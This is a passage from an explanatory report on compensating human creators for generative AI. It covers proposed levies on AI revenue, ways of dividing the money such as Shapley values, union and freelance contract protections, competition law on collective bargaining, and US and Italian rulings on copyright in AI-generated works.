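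Senftleben, quoted in Jotwell, gives a practical reason for charging at this stage. Every company that offers a system in the EU would owe the money, even if it trained the system abroad, and a start-up would pay nothing until it had revenue.

Senftleben suggests that the charge could in theory be high enough to offset the lower cost of generating work. For the book cover described earlier, that would mean adding £630 to a £20 subscription to match the union minimum of £650. A subscriber making a birthday card would pay the same surcharge. Any charge a government is likely to accept would raise money but leave generated work cheaper than commissioned work.

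| | Statutory licence on training | Levy on AI revenue | Charge on outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Copying works to train a model | Earning revenue from AI | Offering a system that can replace human work |
| Who pays | Developer | AI company | Provider of the system |
| Base | Percentage of AI revenue | Percentage of turnover | Share of revenue from generating creative content |
| Who collects | Automated clearing system or collecting society | Tax authority or collecting society | Collecting societies |
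| Who receives | Creators and other copyright owners | Whoever the law names | Human authors, directly or through cultural funds |

### The European and Indian proposals

The most specific European figure comes from Axel Voss, the German member who drafted the European Parliament's *Report on copyright and generative artificial intelligence*. In his explanatory statement, which Parliament did not vote on, he called for an immediate flat-rate fee of 5 to 7% of global turnover until permanent rules were in place. He also wanted copyright owners to have an opt-out, so his fee would not have removed their right to refuse.

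In March 2026, the European Parliament adopted the resolution *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026) by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions. Parliament opposed giving AI companies a global licence to train in exchange for a flat-rate payment, and said copyright owners must remain free to refuse and to set their own price. It preferred voluntary collective licences, negotiated sector by sector, but also asked the European Commission to examine payment for past training.

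The resolution is not binding. In its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), the European Commission says it will explore ways to make licences easier to agree and is preparing a review of the 2019 copyright directive. It does not mention a levy or flat-rate fee. Compulsory payment has academic support in Europe, but the Parliament has rejected the flat-rate version and the Commission has not proposed one.

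In December 2025, a working paper from India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade went further, recommending a mandatory licence for AI training. Developers could copy any work they had lawful access to, and owners could not refuse. Developers would owe royalties only once they commercialised their systems, and a government-appointed committee would set the rates. A central non-profit body made up of rightsholders' organisations would collect and distribute the money. Nasscom, which represents Indian technology companies, dissented. The paper opened a consultation and did not itself change the law.

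Under the Indian plan, training triggers the legal duty to pay, as in Peukert's scheme, but a developer pays nothing until it has a product to sell, as in Senftleben's.

### What a levy would raise

If AI companies earned $20 billion, a 5% levy would raise $1 billion, or $200 each for five million creators sharing it equally. If the collecting society deducted 13%, the rate PRS charges for BBC television, each creator would receive $174. A creator whose contract gives half of that to a publisher would keep $87.

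Using Anthropic's reported revenue gives a similar result. In its February 2026 fundraising announcement, the company put its run-rate revenue, meaning recent sales projected over a full year, at $14 billion. A 5% levy on that would raise $700 million, or $140 for each of the five million creators before deductions. Voss's upper rate of 7% would raise $980 million, or $196 each.

Other companies would pay too, and AI revenue is growing quickly, so the total could become several times larger. But the number of claimants is just as uncertain. The European Parliament counts around eight million people working in the EU's cultural and creative sector alone. Not all of them are creators, but if all eight million split the $700 million equally, each would get about $88.

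These sums are small compared with the fee for a commission. To pay five million creators the fee for one book jacket each (£650, or roughly $860), a levy would have to raise $4.3 billion, more than a fifth of the assumed $20 billion in revenue.

### Dividing the money

Equal shares are the cheapest to administer because nobody has to measure anything. But a hobbyist who once posted a drawing would receive as much as a full-time illustrator unless the rules defined who counts as a professional.

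Paying by the number of works used favours whoever supplies the most. In *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, Chaimanowong (2026) reports that the picture library Shutterstock distributes its contributor fund this way, and warns that the method may encourage people to submit many generated works to claim a bigger share. Administrators would then need a reliable way of detecting those works, which does not yet exist.

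Another approach is to divide the money according to past use, such as broadcasts, sales and licences. Collecting societies already keep many of these records, and Senftleben expects them to add AI money to their normal payments at little extra cost. He also suggests giving more to genres that often appear in users' prompts. Past use works fairly well as a measure for broadcast music but less well for illustrators, whose clients usually pay them directly, leaving no central record.

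The most ambitious method tries to measure what each creator contributed to the model. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe are the only illustrators in a training collection. Ana and Ben draw in almost the same style, while Chloe makes linocuts. A model trained on only Ana's work or only Ben's earns £60. A model trained on both also earns £60, because the second set of drawings adds nothing new. Chloe's linocuts always add £60, so a model trained on all three illustrators' work earns £120.

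A simple test is to remove one creator and check how much revenue disappears. Removing Ana loses no revenue because Ben's drawings remain, and removing Ben loses none because Ana's remain. Chloe would therefore get £60 and the other two nothing, even though half of the revenue depends on having at least one of Ana and Ben. The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, deals with this by adding the creators one at a time in every possible order. Each creator's share is the average amount of revenue that he or she adds.

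| Order in which creators join | Ana adds | Ben adds | Chloe adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Chloe | £60 | £0 | £60 |
| Ana, Chloe, Ben | £60 | £0 | £60 |
| Ben, Ana, Chloe | £0 | £60 | £60 |
| Ben, Chloe, Ana | £0 | £60 | £60 |
| Chloe, Ana, Ben | £60 | £0 | £60 |
| Chloe, Ben, Ana | £0 | £60 | £60 |
| Average | £30 | £30 | £60 |

The shares add up to the full £120, and Ana and Ben split the value that either could have supplied. To compare this with the other rules, suppose Ana made 80 of the 100 pictures in the collection, and Ben and Chloe made ten each. Suppose also that publishers licensed six of Ana's pictures, three of Ben's and one of Chloe's last year.

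| Rule | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | £40 | £40 | £40 |
| Number of works | £96 | £12 | £12 |
| Past use | £72 | £36 | £12 |
| Shapley value | £30 | £30 | £60 |

Chloe's share varies from £12 to £60, so the rule for dividing the pool could matter more to her than whether the levy is 5% or 7%.

Calculating exact Shapley values for a large model takes an impractical amount of computation. Three creators require training and testing seven versions of the model, one for each possible combination. With 20 creators the number is over a million, and each additional creator roughly doubles it. Chaimanowong considers the method practical only for sharing revenue among a few major data providers. Researchers have tried shortcuts, such as training a second model to estimate the values or building the calculation into the original training run.

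A related technique, the influence function, estimates how the model would change if one training example counted for slightly more. It avoids retraining, but it takes heavy computation for a model with billions of parameters, and researchers dispute whether its results are valid at that size. Both methods also need a definition of value before anyone can calculate a share. A developer could measure revenue or how accurately the model reconstructs pictures, and the choice might change who gets paid.

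The removal test is also less useful for large collections because, as Liang and Lu described, models depend less on any single work as the collection grows. Where this holds, a royalty based on removing one work at a time would pay most creators almost nothing. Shapley values would still divide the whole pool, but into very small amounts.

Paying creators according to accurate measurements of their contribution may also leave some with too little to keep supplying training data. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform with two creators of different quality. In the model, equal shares keep both supplying data, though payment also increases displacement. Weighting the shares by contribution gives more to the better creator and may not leave enough to retain one whose work adds little to the AI. A workable scheme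 would probably measure contribution only between large catalogues or genres, then divide the money within each by past use.

### Whether collective payment can work

Pamela Samuelson, an American copyright scholar, doubts that collective licensing suits AI training. Senftleben quotes her objections from an earlier article on fair use. She expects that administering a scheme for billions of works and a huge number of owners would be very difficult and would absorb a significant part of the revenue. Individual payments would probably be too small to help creators much financially. If many countries set up their own schemes, the combined cost might make generative AI too expensive to develop, especially for smaller companies.

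Senftleben replies that she is criticising a more precise system than the one he wants. Under his lump-sum scheme, collecting societies would divide the money by genre or spend it on literature and art projects, without calculating a price for each work. He relies on a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice about Austria's levy for private copying. The court allowed Austria to direct half of the income to social and cultural institutions, as long as the institutions benefited the people entitled to payment and did not discriminate against foreigners. It accepted that calculating each author's loss was close to impossible.

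Gervais and Finlay (2026), in *Collective Management*, are also confident, calling collecting societies "uniquely equipped" for the task, but a licensing body published the paper.

Senftleben answers the objection about administration better than the one about small payments. Instead of sending every creator $200, a fund could give one in fifty a $10,000 grant. That might pay for a good picture book, but the illustrator who lost a cover commission may not get a grant.

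The danger of overlapping national schemes depends on which revenue they charge. If 20 countries each charged 5% of worldwide turnover, as Voss's formula would allow, they would take a company's entire revenue. Charging only on sales within each country avoids this, and Senftleben argues that a company making money in several countries can afford to contribute in each. But a European levy on European sales would raise much less than the global figures above.

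### Publishers and creators

Money for copyright owners may not reach the people who made the works. A scheme that pays only the current owner would give nothing to an illustrator who has assigned her copyright. Peukert acknowledges this problem and cites economic research that found that publishers and other intermediaries receive a large share of copyright income. He also notes that the number of songwriters and publishers per track has tripled over 60 years, which makes each payment harder to divide.

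The law could reserve part of the money for authors and prevent them from signing it away, much as PRS protects the writer's share of a broadcast royalty. Senftleben's rule would direct the money to funds that support human authors, so a publisher could not claim it merely by owning an old catalogue.

A German proposal would put conditions on publishers instead. According to heise online's *Legal scholars*, the legal scholar Josef Drexl proposes a levy that AI companies would pay to the press and creatives, and a separate citizens' levy for journalism. Voters would choose each year which press publishers received money from the citizens' levy. To qualify, a publisher would have to spend a minimum share of its costs on paying journalists, which would discourage it from replacing them with AI. Book publishers that want money from an AI levy could similarly be required to spend a minimum share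 of their costs on illustrators' and authors' fees.

In a submission on urheber.info, creators' groups warn the Commission against applying one solution to every art form, because the harm and the appropriate remedy differ between sectors. A levy can accommodate these differences because one collection system can support different rules for dividing the money. But someone would still have to decide how much goes to music and how much to illustration, and the music societies already have better records and more experienced negotiators.

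### What creators give up

Creators who cannot refuse the use of their work depend on the authority that sets the rate. If the rate is too low, they can lobby or go to court, but they can't withdraw their work. Peukert's scheme, for example, aims to pay only enough to maintain the supply of new work, whereas creators could hold out for more in a market where use required their permission.

Senftleben replies that the right to refuse often produces no income either, because developers can train elsewhere or on other works, and that their models then learn from less European material. Peukert adds that a small number of owners, such as stock photography sites, account for most opt-outs, so the works left for training are not representative. These are good arguments for a levy as a source of income, but they do not resolve the objection of an illustrator who would refuse at any price.

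Some proposals try to give creators both payment and a right to refuse. Frank Pasquale and Haochen Sun would combine a levy with a simpler opt-out, though Sag argues that such schemes cannot work at the scale of the internet. An output charge makes the combination easier to justify because it compensates creators for competition. An illustrator could keep her work out of training and still claim a share when generated pictures take her clients. Her claim would be weaker under a training licence, since the developer would not have used her work.

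International law may limit governments' ability to replace the right to refuse with a right to payment. Parliament recalled in its resolution that copyright exceptions in the EU must satisfy the three-step test in the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty. The test allows exceptions only in special cases that do not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm the author's legitimate interests. Voluntary licences, such as the one the German collecting society GEMA offers for both training and outputs, make it easier to argue that selling training rights is now part of normal exploitation. A compulsory licence may therefore become harder to defend as the voluntary market grows. Senftleben's output charge would face the same difficulty because it depends on making training free.

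## Protecting commissions by contract and collective bargaining

Training licences and levies pay for works that already exist. An illustrator who loses a cover job to AI has no copyright claim to the lost fee, because she has not drawn the picture. Unions and some creators' associations therefore want to protect commissions through agreements that set out when buyers may use generated work and what they owe if they do. According to Fortune (2026), Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, who runs the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA, called collective bargaining the "fastest and most effective way" to regulate AI. As a union leader, he has an interest in promoting bargaining, but American screenwriters have had enforceable AI rules since 2023, while Congress has left AI training to the courts.

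### How the writers' contract treats generated text

The Writers Guild of America (WGA), the union for American film and television writers, went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. A studio could save money by generating a script with AI and hiring a writer to rewrite it, because a rewrite pays less than a first draft. The WGA (2023) removed this saving in Article 72 of its contract with the studios. Generative AI is not a person, so under Article 72 it cannot be a "writer" and its text cannot be "literary material", the category on which a writer's pay, credit and later rights depend.

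The contract includes an example in which a studio generates a full screenplay and asks a writer to rewrite it. The studio must tell her that AI produced the text and pay her at least the minimum for a screenplay, plus an extra amount for starting without assigned material. If it then hires a second writer to rewrite her version, he is entitled only to the rewrite minimum, because he is starting from a person's script.

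Generated text also does not count as source material for writing credits, which determine residuals, as Americans call royalties on reruns and streaming. For an hour-long streaming drama, the base for residuals is $30,398 for story and teleplay together, or $21,058 for the teleplay alone. A writer who lost her story credit to a generated outline could therefore have lost 31% of her residuals. Since May 2026, a writer with a teleplay credit receives the full residual anyway if nobody else has a story credit. A writer also cannot lose her "separated rights" because of generated text. The Authors Guild's *WGA Agreement Introduces Key Protections for TV and Film Writers Against AI* explains these as rights to exploit the work in other formats, such as books.

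Writers may use AI if the studio consents, and the result still counts as their own writing. A studio cannot make them use a program such as ChatGPT to write.

These rules protect the fees of writers whom studios hire, but they do not require a studio to hire a writer. If a studio filmed a generated script unchanged, Article 72 would not entitle any writer to a fee. The protection also covers only generated text that nobody has published or exploited, so a studio might put a generated story online and then give it to a writer as existing source material. The studios promised not to publish text to evade the rule, but the guild would have to prove that intent.

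The WGA (2026) kept these terms in its new contract, which runs to May 2030, and added a rule on training. A studio must notify the guild in writing if it licenses scripts to an outside company, for payment, to train a commercial AI system that the public can use. If the guild asks, the studio must also meet to discuss the licence, including "remuneration, if any", but the contract does not guarantee writers a share of the money. The rule does not apply if the studio trains its own model or deals with an affiliate. WGA's members' page, *Artificial Intelligence*, describes the notice as "including any remuneration for writers", which sounds firmer than the contract.

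### A charge for synthetic performers

SAG-AFTRA wanted producers to pay a "Tilly tax", named after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood, when they replaced an actor with a synthetic performer. Under the expected proposal, described in TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*, the production would pay a compensation fund as much as it would have paid a union member for the role. Two studio sources told TheWrap that the studios would not consider the proposal because their use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical.

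The union accepted a test instead. According to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), producers state that they do not intend to use a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. They must show this value compared with both a live performance and a digital replica, which is a computer-generated copy of a real actor. They must also notify the union and bargain. If a producer breaks these terms, the union can go to arbitration and seek more than a human actor would have earned. The journalist Molly Se-kyung reports that 91% of voting members approved the agreement, on a turnout of 19%.

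The contract does not define "significant additional value", so the first arbitrations will probably settle what it means. Crabtree-Ireland expects each case to take about a month and believes the delay and uncertainty will discourage producers. That seems reasonable for one character in a film with a fixed schedule, but a producer who could save the cost of a whole cast might accept a month's delay.

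The new terms on digital replicas are more definite because a replica has a real actor to pay. A producer who uses a replica that the actor or another party made now owes at least the minimum daily rate, plus residuals if a live performance would have earned them. The actors' agreement also copies the writers' rule on notice of training licences.

Advertisers had already accepted a version of the Tilly tax. Marcus, Isselin and Faro, who negotiated for the advertisers, explain the terms in *2025 SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contracts MOAs Transform in the Digital Age* (2025). If a commercial has at least one human in a main on-camera role, the producer pays 1.5 session fees for each synthetic performer, plus pension and health contributions and any fees for continued use. If every performer is synthetic, the producer and the union negotiate the contribution, "if any". The table uses a session fee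 of $1,000 and leaves out the fees for continued use.

| Cast of two | Session fees | Contributions at 23.5% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two humans | $2,000 | $470 | $2,470 |
| One human, one synthetic | $2,500 | $587.50 | $3,087.50 |
| Two synthetic | None set | Negotiated, if any | Possibly $0 |

A synthetic performer therefore costs more than a human as long as one human remains in the commercial. The charge may disappear if no humans remain, so an advertiser trying to save money has a reason to replace both actors. The actor who lost the part may also receive nothing directly. *New SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contract Is Now in Effect* (2025), by the law firm Davis+Gilbert, reports that compensation goes to the performer concerned or to the union's pension and health fund, and a synthetic role has no performer to pay.

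A similar charge on the book cover in the earlier example would be one and a half times £650, or £975, on top of the £20 subscription. That would make the generated cover more expensive than the commissioned one, which a levy on AI revenue is unlikely to do. But illustrators have no industry-wide contract with publishers that could impose such a charge.

### Clauses for individual commissions

Most freelancers have to ask for protection one contract at a time. Their associations and agents have drafted four kinds of clauses for this purpose.

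| Clause | What it prevents | Evidence of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| No training | The client training a model on the delivered work | Training files, or a licence to an AI developer |
| No imitation | The client generating more work in the creator's style | Prompts and uploaded reference pictures |
| Disclosure and consent | Either side using generated work without telling the other | Sketches, drafts and layered image files |
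| AI use fee | The client getting AI use for the price of one job | The client's records of how it used the files |

The Authors Guild, an American association of writers, publishes a no-training clause in its *AI-Related Model Publishing Contract Clauses*. Under the clause, the author keeps all rights to use the book for AI training and outputs, but the publisher may use internal AI tools for ordinary tasks such as marketing. A group of illustration agencies announced its own clause in ITSme Society's *Preventing an AI Generated Visual Future* (2023). Another agency added a ban on training to its standard terms in late 2024, as Jacky Winter's *Dear Jacky* recounts.

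A ban on training is most useful against fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a small collection so that it produces similar work. A publisher with forty of an illustrator's finished drawings could use them to replace her, whereas a developer that scrapes the web doesn't need any particular illustrator's work. Artists interviewed for Variety VIP+'s *Why Studios Training AI on Artist Work Has Risks* expected studio fine-tuning to shrink teams or leave artists cleaning up AI output. The Concept Art Association hired a lawyer to draft wording that artists can use, but one interviewee doubted that studios would accept a complete ban.

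A contract written before the AI boom may still offer some protection. The Association of Illustrators' template from that period limits the client to stated uses, and a licence to print a book cover arguably doesn't cover training a model. But if an American court found the training to be fair use, the illustrator would need a separate contractual promise not to train on the work. A claim based on that promise might also fail, because some US courts have dismissed contract claims that merely repeat a copyright claim. In Singapore, a contract cannot take away the right to copy for data analysis.

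Illustrators can try to gain control over the use of their style, which copyright does not give them, by banning imitation in their contracts. According to The Bookseller's *ITSme Society illustration agencies introduce Protection Against AI clause in contracts*, clients of the ITSme agencies need the illustrator's consent to use technologies that can generate work in the same style or genre. Read literally, this would stop a publisher from using almost any image generator without consent, though a court might well read it more narrowly. A clause that stopped the client from uploading the illustrator's pictures as references or naming her in a prompt would be easier to apply.

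Under the Authors Guild's disclosure terms, authors must disclose any generated text and keep it to a minimal amount (the guild suggests 5%), and publishers need the author's consent before they use a generated cover, narration or translation. The consent requirement also protects illustrators, narrators and translators, who are not parties to the contract. A novelist can refuse a generated cover before the publisher has approached an illustrator or signed a contract with one. This protection depends on the publisher agreeing to the clause and the novelist wanting a human illustrator.

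Buyers want disclosure as well. The European Commission's IP Helpdesk (2024) advises businesses to ask designers for a commitment to originality, with a right to end the contract and recover the fee. In a presentation on such clauses, the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit asks how a client would prove a breach. Proof is also difficult for innocent creators. *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) quotes an artist who records the making of most pieces for fear of a false accusation.

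The last kind of clause allows AI use for an extra fee. Traffic NYC's *How to factor in AI usage fees for commercial projects* suggests adding 50% to the basic usage fee if the client may use the art in AI systems to create derivative content for its own brand or campaign. If the client wants exclusive AI rights, the suggested price is often a full buyout. On a £650 cover, the 50% addition would be £325. If the publisher then generated one cover that it would otherwise have commissioned from the artist for £650, she would lose twice what she gained.

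All these clauses are hard to enforce because most of the evidence against a client is on the client's computers. An illustrator may have to sue to see it, and the legal costs could far exceed the fee in dispute. A right to inspect the client's records would help, as would a fixed payment for each breach. The main effect of a clause on a large publisher may be that its lawyers tell staff not to upload the pictures. The Australian Society of Authors reports that some publishers may resist AI wording, but it urges both sides to put their intentions in writing to avoid later disputes.

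### Training rights after assignment

If an illustrator has assigned her copyright to a publisher, the publisher can license her work for AI training without asking her. The Authors Guild therefore warns authors who sign all-rights deals, which many educational publishers insist on, to reserve AI rights expressly. It also suggests that authors receive 80% to 90% of the income when a publisher sells a training licence.

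In an invented example, a publisher licenses its cover pictures to an AI developer for £50 each. The table uses the middle of the Authors Guild's suggested range.

| Illustrator's contract | Who can sell the training licence? | Illustrator's income from one cover |
|---|---|---|
| Licence for this book only | Illustrator | £50, if she finds a buyer |
| Assignment with no AI terms | Publisher | £0 |
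| Assignment with AI rights reserved | Illustrator | £50, if she finds a buyer |
| Assignment with 85% of AI income | Publisher | £42.50 |

A developer is unlikely to negotiate with one illustrator over one picture, so the 85% share could be worth more in practice than the right to sell alone. An illustrator who objects to training at any price would still want the reservation.

Authors also need to check when the publisher will pay them. Suppose an author received a $5,000 advance and her book has earned back $2,000 of it. If her share of an AI training licence is $850, the publisher would typically set that sum against the remaining $3,000 and pay her no cash. The Authors Guild offers optional contract wording that makes the publisher pay the author's share within 30 days instead.

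Screenwriters usually have less control, because the studio generally owns the script as a work made for hire. In 2023 the WGA reserved the right to argue that AI training falls within the rights that some writers retain, and the studios can still dispute this.

The EU's 2019 copyright directive gives authors some protection that they do not need to negotiate. Those who license or transfer their rights are entitled to appropriate and proportionate payment, and they can claim more if the original fee turns out to be disproportionately low compared with what the work later earns. A valuable training deal could support such a claim, but a £50 licence for a single cover probably would not.

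### Freelancers and competition law

Few visual artists can rely on a union. Jiang and colleagues surveyed 378 professional visual artists, mostly in the United States. Although 38% worked in an industry with organised labour, only 12% belonged to a union, and 57% said AI had reduced their individual bargaining power. The researchers recruited mainly through online communities and warn that a survey about workplace impacts may attract people with strong negative views.

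Competition law makes it harder for freelancers to organise because it generally treats a self-employed person as a business, and businesses that agree on prices may be operating a cartel. Employees can bargain together over wages, but freelance illustrators who jointly refused to illustrate covers for less than a set price could face a price-fixing claim. In 1990, the US Supreme Court ruled against self-employed lawyers in Washington who had stopped taking court-appointed cases until the city raised their fees. In *FNV Kunsten* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice held that competition law applied to minimum fees a Dutch union had negotiated for self-employed substitute musicians in orchestras, unless the musicians were employees in all but name.

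American screenwriters can bargain collectively because studios employ them, and the studio then usually owns the script. An illustrator who keeps her copyright can charge reuse fees, but that independence makes her look more like a business than a worker who can bargain. US law has begun to change on this point. In 2022, a federal appeals court allowed self-employed jockeys in Puerto Rico to refuse to race in a dispute over pay, because the dispute concerned their labour. An illustrator hired to draw a new cover could make a similar argument. A photographer who licenses a picture from her files would find it harder, because she is selling the use of work she already owns.

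In September 2022, the European Commission issued guidelines to reduce the legal risk of collective bargaining for self-employed people who work alone and rely mainly on their own labour. Under the guidelines, competition law does not apply to collective agreements on working conditions, including pay, for people whose position is comparable to that of employees. Anyone who earns at least half of their annual work income from one client is in this group. The Commission will also not act against agreements with a client that has at least ten staff or an annual turnover above €2 million, or against agreements that authors and performers make under the 2019 copyright directive.

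For example, an illustrator who earns €16,000 of her €30,000 income from one publisher meets the half-income test. An illustrator who earns equal amounts from ten clients does not, but she can still join others in bargaining with a large publisher. In principle, their agreement could include a fee for each cover the publisher generates with AI.

The guidelines do not oblige publishers to negotiate, and they do not bind national courts. They also have no force in the UK.

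Other countries have changed the law. Ireland's competition authority objected in 2004 to minimum fees for self-employed voice-over actors, but a 2017 law allowed them to bargain collectively, along with session musicians and freelance journalists. Canada's Status of the Artist Act lets self-employed artists bargain with federal institutions and broadcasters. In 2014, Canada's Supreme Court held that this bargaining could include minimum fees for the use of existing works. Since 2021, Australian businesses with a turnover below A$10 million have been able to bargain as a group once they lodge a short notice. Australian illustrators could therefore seek a joint agreement on AI-generated covers without waiting for the government to decide its policy on AI training.

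### Buyers who never commission

A clause in a commission contract does not bind a client who never commissions the work. The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI* reports that some of the Japanese freelancers surveyed lost contracts altogether when clients switched to generative AI. Such a client owes nothing under a no-imitation clause unless one from an earlier contract still applies.

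An industry agreement can bind some of these buyers, because a company that signs it makes promises about all its productions. The commercials contract can therefore require a fee for a role that no actor plays. If large publishers signed a similar agreement with illustrators, they could owe a fee for a generated cover even if they hired nobody. Publishers would have to sign voluntarily or because illustrators could credibly refuse to work for them. That threat weakens as generators improve, so creators have a reason to seek long agreements while buyers still need their work.

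Self-published novelists, small businesses and new production companies would mostly remain outside the agreement. A charge that applied only to signatories would also give their competitors a cost advantage. If a signatory publisher paid £995 for a generated cover and a rival paid £20, the signatory would have a reason not to renew the agreement.

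## What the buyer of a generated work owns

A buyer may have a commercial reason to hire a person even if no contract or union agreement requires it. Copyright protects only what humans create, so rivals may be free to copy a generated picture, text or tune. If buyers care enough about preventing copying, the human authorship requirement could preserve some commissions without a new law.

### What the Thaler case decided

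Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise* and named his AI system as its author. He said the system had made the picture without any human contribution. The US Copyright Office refused, and Thaler sued in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. He lost in a district court in 2023 and in a federal appeals court in March 2025. The appeals court reasoned that the Copyright Act treats authors as human throughout. For example, the length of a copyright normally depends on the author's lifespan, which a machine does not have. The court did not decide whether the Constitution also requires a human author.

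On 2 March 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. That left the appeals court's ruling in place, but it does not mean the justices agreed with it, and courts in other parts of the country remain free to disagree. Thaler had also argued that he was the author because he built and used the system, but the appeals court held that he had raised this argument too late. The ruling therefore decided that a machine cannot be the author, but not how much a person using one must contribute, which is what a publisher needs to know if its designer typed forty prompts and repainted the sky.

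### What the Copyright Office will register

American owners normally have to register a work before they can sue over it, so the U.S. Copyright Office's practice matters even though the courts make the final decision. The Office explained in its January 2025 report that applicants must disclose any generated material that is more than trivial and describe what a person contributed. By then it had registered hundreds of works containing generated material, but each registration covered only the human contribution.

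The Copyright Office holds that prompts alone do not make the user an author, because she does not control how the model expresses her idea. It compared the user to a client who commissions an artist. A client who describes a picture in detail is not its author unless the artist merely transcribes what the client has already worked out. Unlike an illustrator, however, a generator has no copyright to transfer to the buyer.

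To illustrate users' lack of control over generated images, the US Copyright Office prompted a generator for a bespectacled cat in a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. The image lacked some of what the prompt requested, such as highly detailed wood. It also included details the prompt had not specified, such as the cat's breed and pose and a human hand holding the newspaper. The same prompt produced a very different cat the second time. In the Office's view, a user who keeps revising a prompt gets more pictures to choose from but no more control over any of them. The hours she spends do not strengthen her claim to copyright either, because US law does not grant copyright for effort.

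Copyright scholars Pamela Samuelson, Matthew Sag and a colleague disagreed, telling the Copyright Office that a person should count as the author if her instructions are detailed enough for the output to reflect her original conception. A publishers' association compared repeated prompting to a painter adding paint until the canvas matches her vision. The Authors Guild thought it was more like spinning a roulette wheel. Daniel Gervais, another copyright scholar, argued that a shopper who wants a painting of an elephant at sunset does not become its author by finding one in a gallery.

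The gallery comparison fits a user who types one line and picks a favourite, but it is less convincing for one who studies each result and corrects it. The Office accepted that future tools might give users enough control, but warned that tools which rewrite prompts automatically could reduce that control. Even a model that followed every instruction would fill in whatever the prompt left out.

A user has a stronger claim if she starts with her own drawing. The artist Kris Kashtanova drew a mask with roses growing from it, uploaded the drawing and prompted a generator to turn it into a photorealistic cyborg. The result kept the outline of the mask, the position of the features and the arrangement of the stems. The Copyright Office registered the picture, *Rose Enigma*, but only for the parts of the drawing that were still visible, not for the realistic lips or the lighting. It refused to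 register *Suryast*, an image made by an app that repainted a user's photograph in the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. The photograph was no longer clearly visible in the result.

People can also get copyright in an arrangement of generated material. Kashtanova's comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* combined human-written text with pictures from the generator Midjourney. In 2023 the US Copyright Office limited its registration to the text and the selection and arrangement of words and pictures. A rival could therefore copy a single picture from the comic, but could not reproduce its pages. The Office generally does not register an arrangement of only two or three elements, so a generated picture with a slogan across it would probably not qualify.

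A single picture can count as an arrangement if a person has put enough parts together. Kent Keirsey, who runs the image-software company Invoke, generated a woman's face and then selected areas of it to regenerate, about 35 times. The US Copyright Office at first refused to register the finished picture, *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, but registered it in January 2025 after Keirsey supplied a time-lapse recording of the process. The registration covers the way he selected and arranged the generated parts, so a rival could still reuse the woman's spaghetti-like hair on a different face.

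Law professor Edward Lee welcomed the Office's openness to copyright in AI output that users edit. But in *Copyright Office Report on Authorship & AI (PDF)* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025), he doubted that this kind of editing can be separated from repeated prompting. He has a point, since a user who regenerates one corner of a picture does not control how the model draws it. The Office answers that the user at least controls which element goes where.

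If a designer repaints part of a generated picture by hand and her changes are original enough, copyright covers the changes but not the generated picture itself.

### Two disputes over prompts

A court in Colorado may soon rule on the Office's position on prompts. Jason Allen used at least 624 prompts to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* in Midjourney, edited the result in other software and won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. The Office was willing to consider his edits, but Allen refused to give up his claim to the part Midjourney generated, and he sued in 2024.

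According to Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter*, Allen compares using the generator to using a camera, while the Office says he is claiming expression that Midjourney created. Artificial Inventor Project's *Allen v Perlmutter* notes that Lee filed a brief supporting Allen. In January, the government's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) asked the judge to rule for the Office without a trial. Law360 listed no ruling as of June 2026.

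The camera comparison works well for effort, because a photographer can own a picture that took a fraction of a second to make. It is weaker on control because, according to the Office's report, a nature photographer who leaves a camera running still chooses its angle, location and exposure, even if she cannot choose when an animal walks past.

The other dispute involves far fewer prompts and probably much more money. It concerns Tung Tung Sahur, a wooden drum with a face, human limbs and a baseball bat. The character is one of the best known in "Italian brainrot", a group of AI-generated memes popular with children. WNYC's *A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art* reports that a young Indonesian known as Noxa made it in 15 minutes with seven prompts. Mementum Lab, a French company that represents Noxa, asked the makers of the video game *Steal a Brainrot* to negotiate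 a licence. The game's makers went to court instead, arguing that nobody owns the character because AI created it.

Mementum's lawyer replied that a drawing made in 30 seconds can be copyrighted. It can, but the person who draws it decides where each line goes. Mark McKenna, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, thought the character might still qualify for copyright because the standard of originality is low.

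Mementum has not tried to register a US copyright and has countersued over trademark infringement. On 21 July 2026 the California judge allowed both sides to amend their claims. The game company's lawyer told GamesBeat (*The battle over Tung Tung Tung Sahur*) that he would probably file another motion to dismiss. The case could therefore take years and might end on trademark grounds without a decision on authorship.

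The character's representatives, a French rights company and two creators, asked the Court of Genoa for an urgent order to stop the sale of brainrot trading cards, figures and sticker albums. The court refused on 6 November 2026, according to The Tokyo Ticker's *Six prompts, 15 minutes, no copyright* (2026), a blog post that relies on press accounts of the ruling. The claimants had submitted a reconstruction of the ChatGPT session, with six prompts and a seventh whose result the user had discarded. The judge found that the reconstruction did not show authorship and ordered the claimants to pay about €8,059 towards the other side's legal fees. The decision is provisional, and the claimants can still argue unfair competition at a full trial.

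In 2018 the same court had ruled for an architect who made a picture of a flower with fractal software. It recognised her as the author and held that the Italian broadcaster RAI had infringed her copyright, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Artificial intelligence, machine learning and creativity in visual art*. Her software could make random changes, but it also let her adjust shapes, colours and positions directly.

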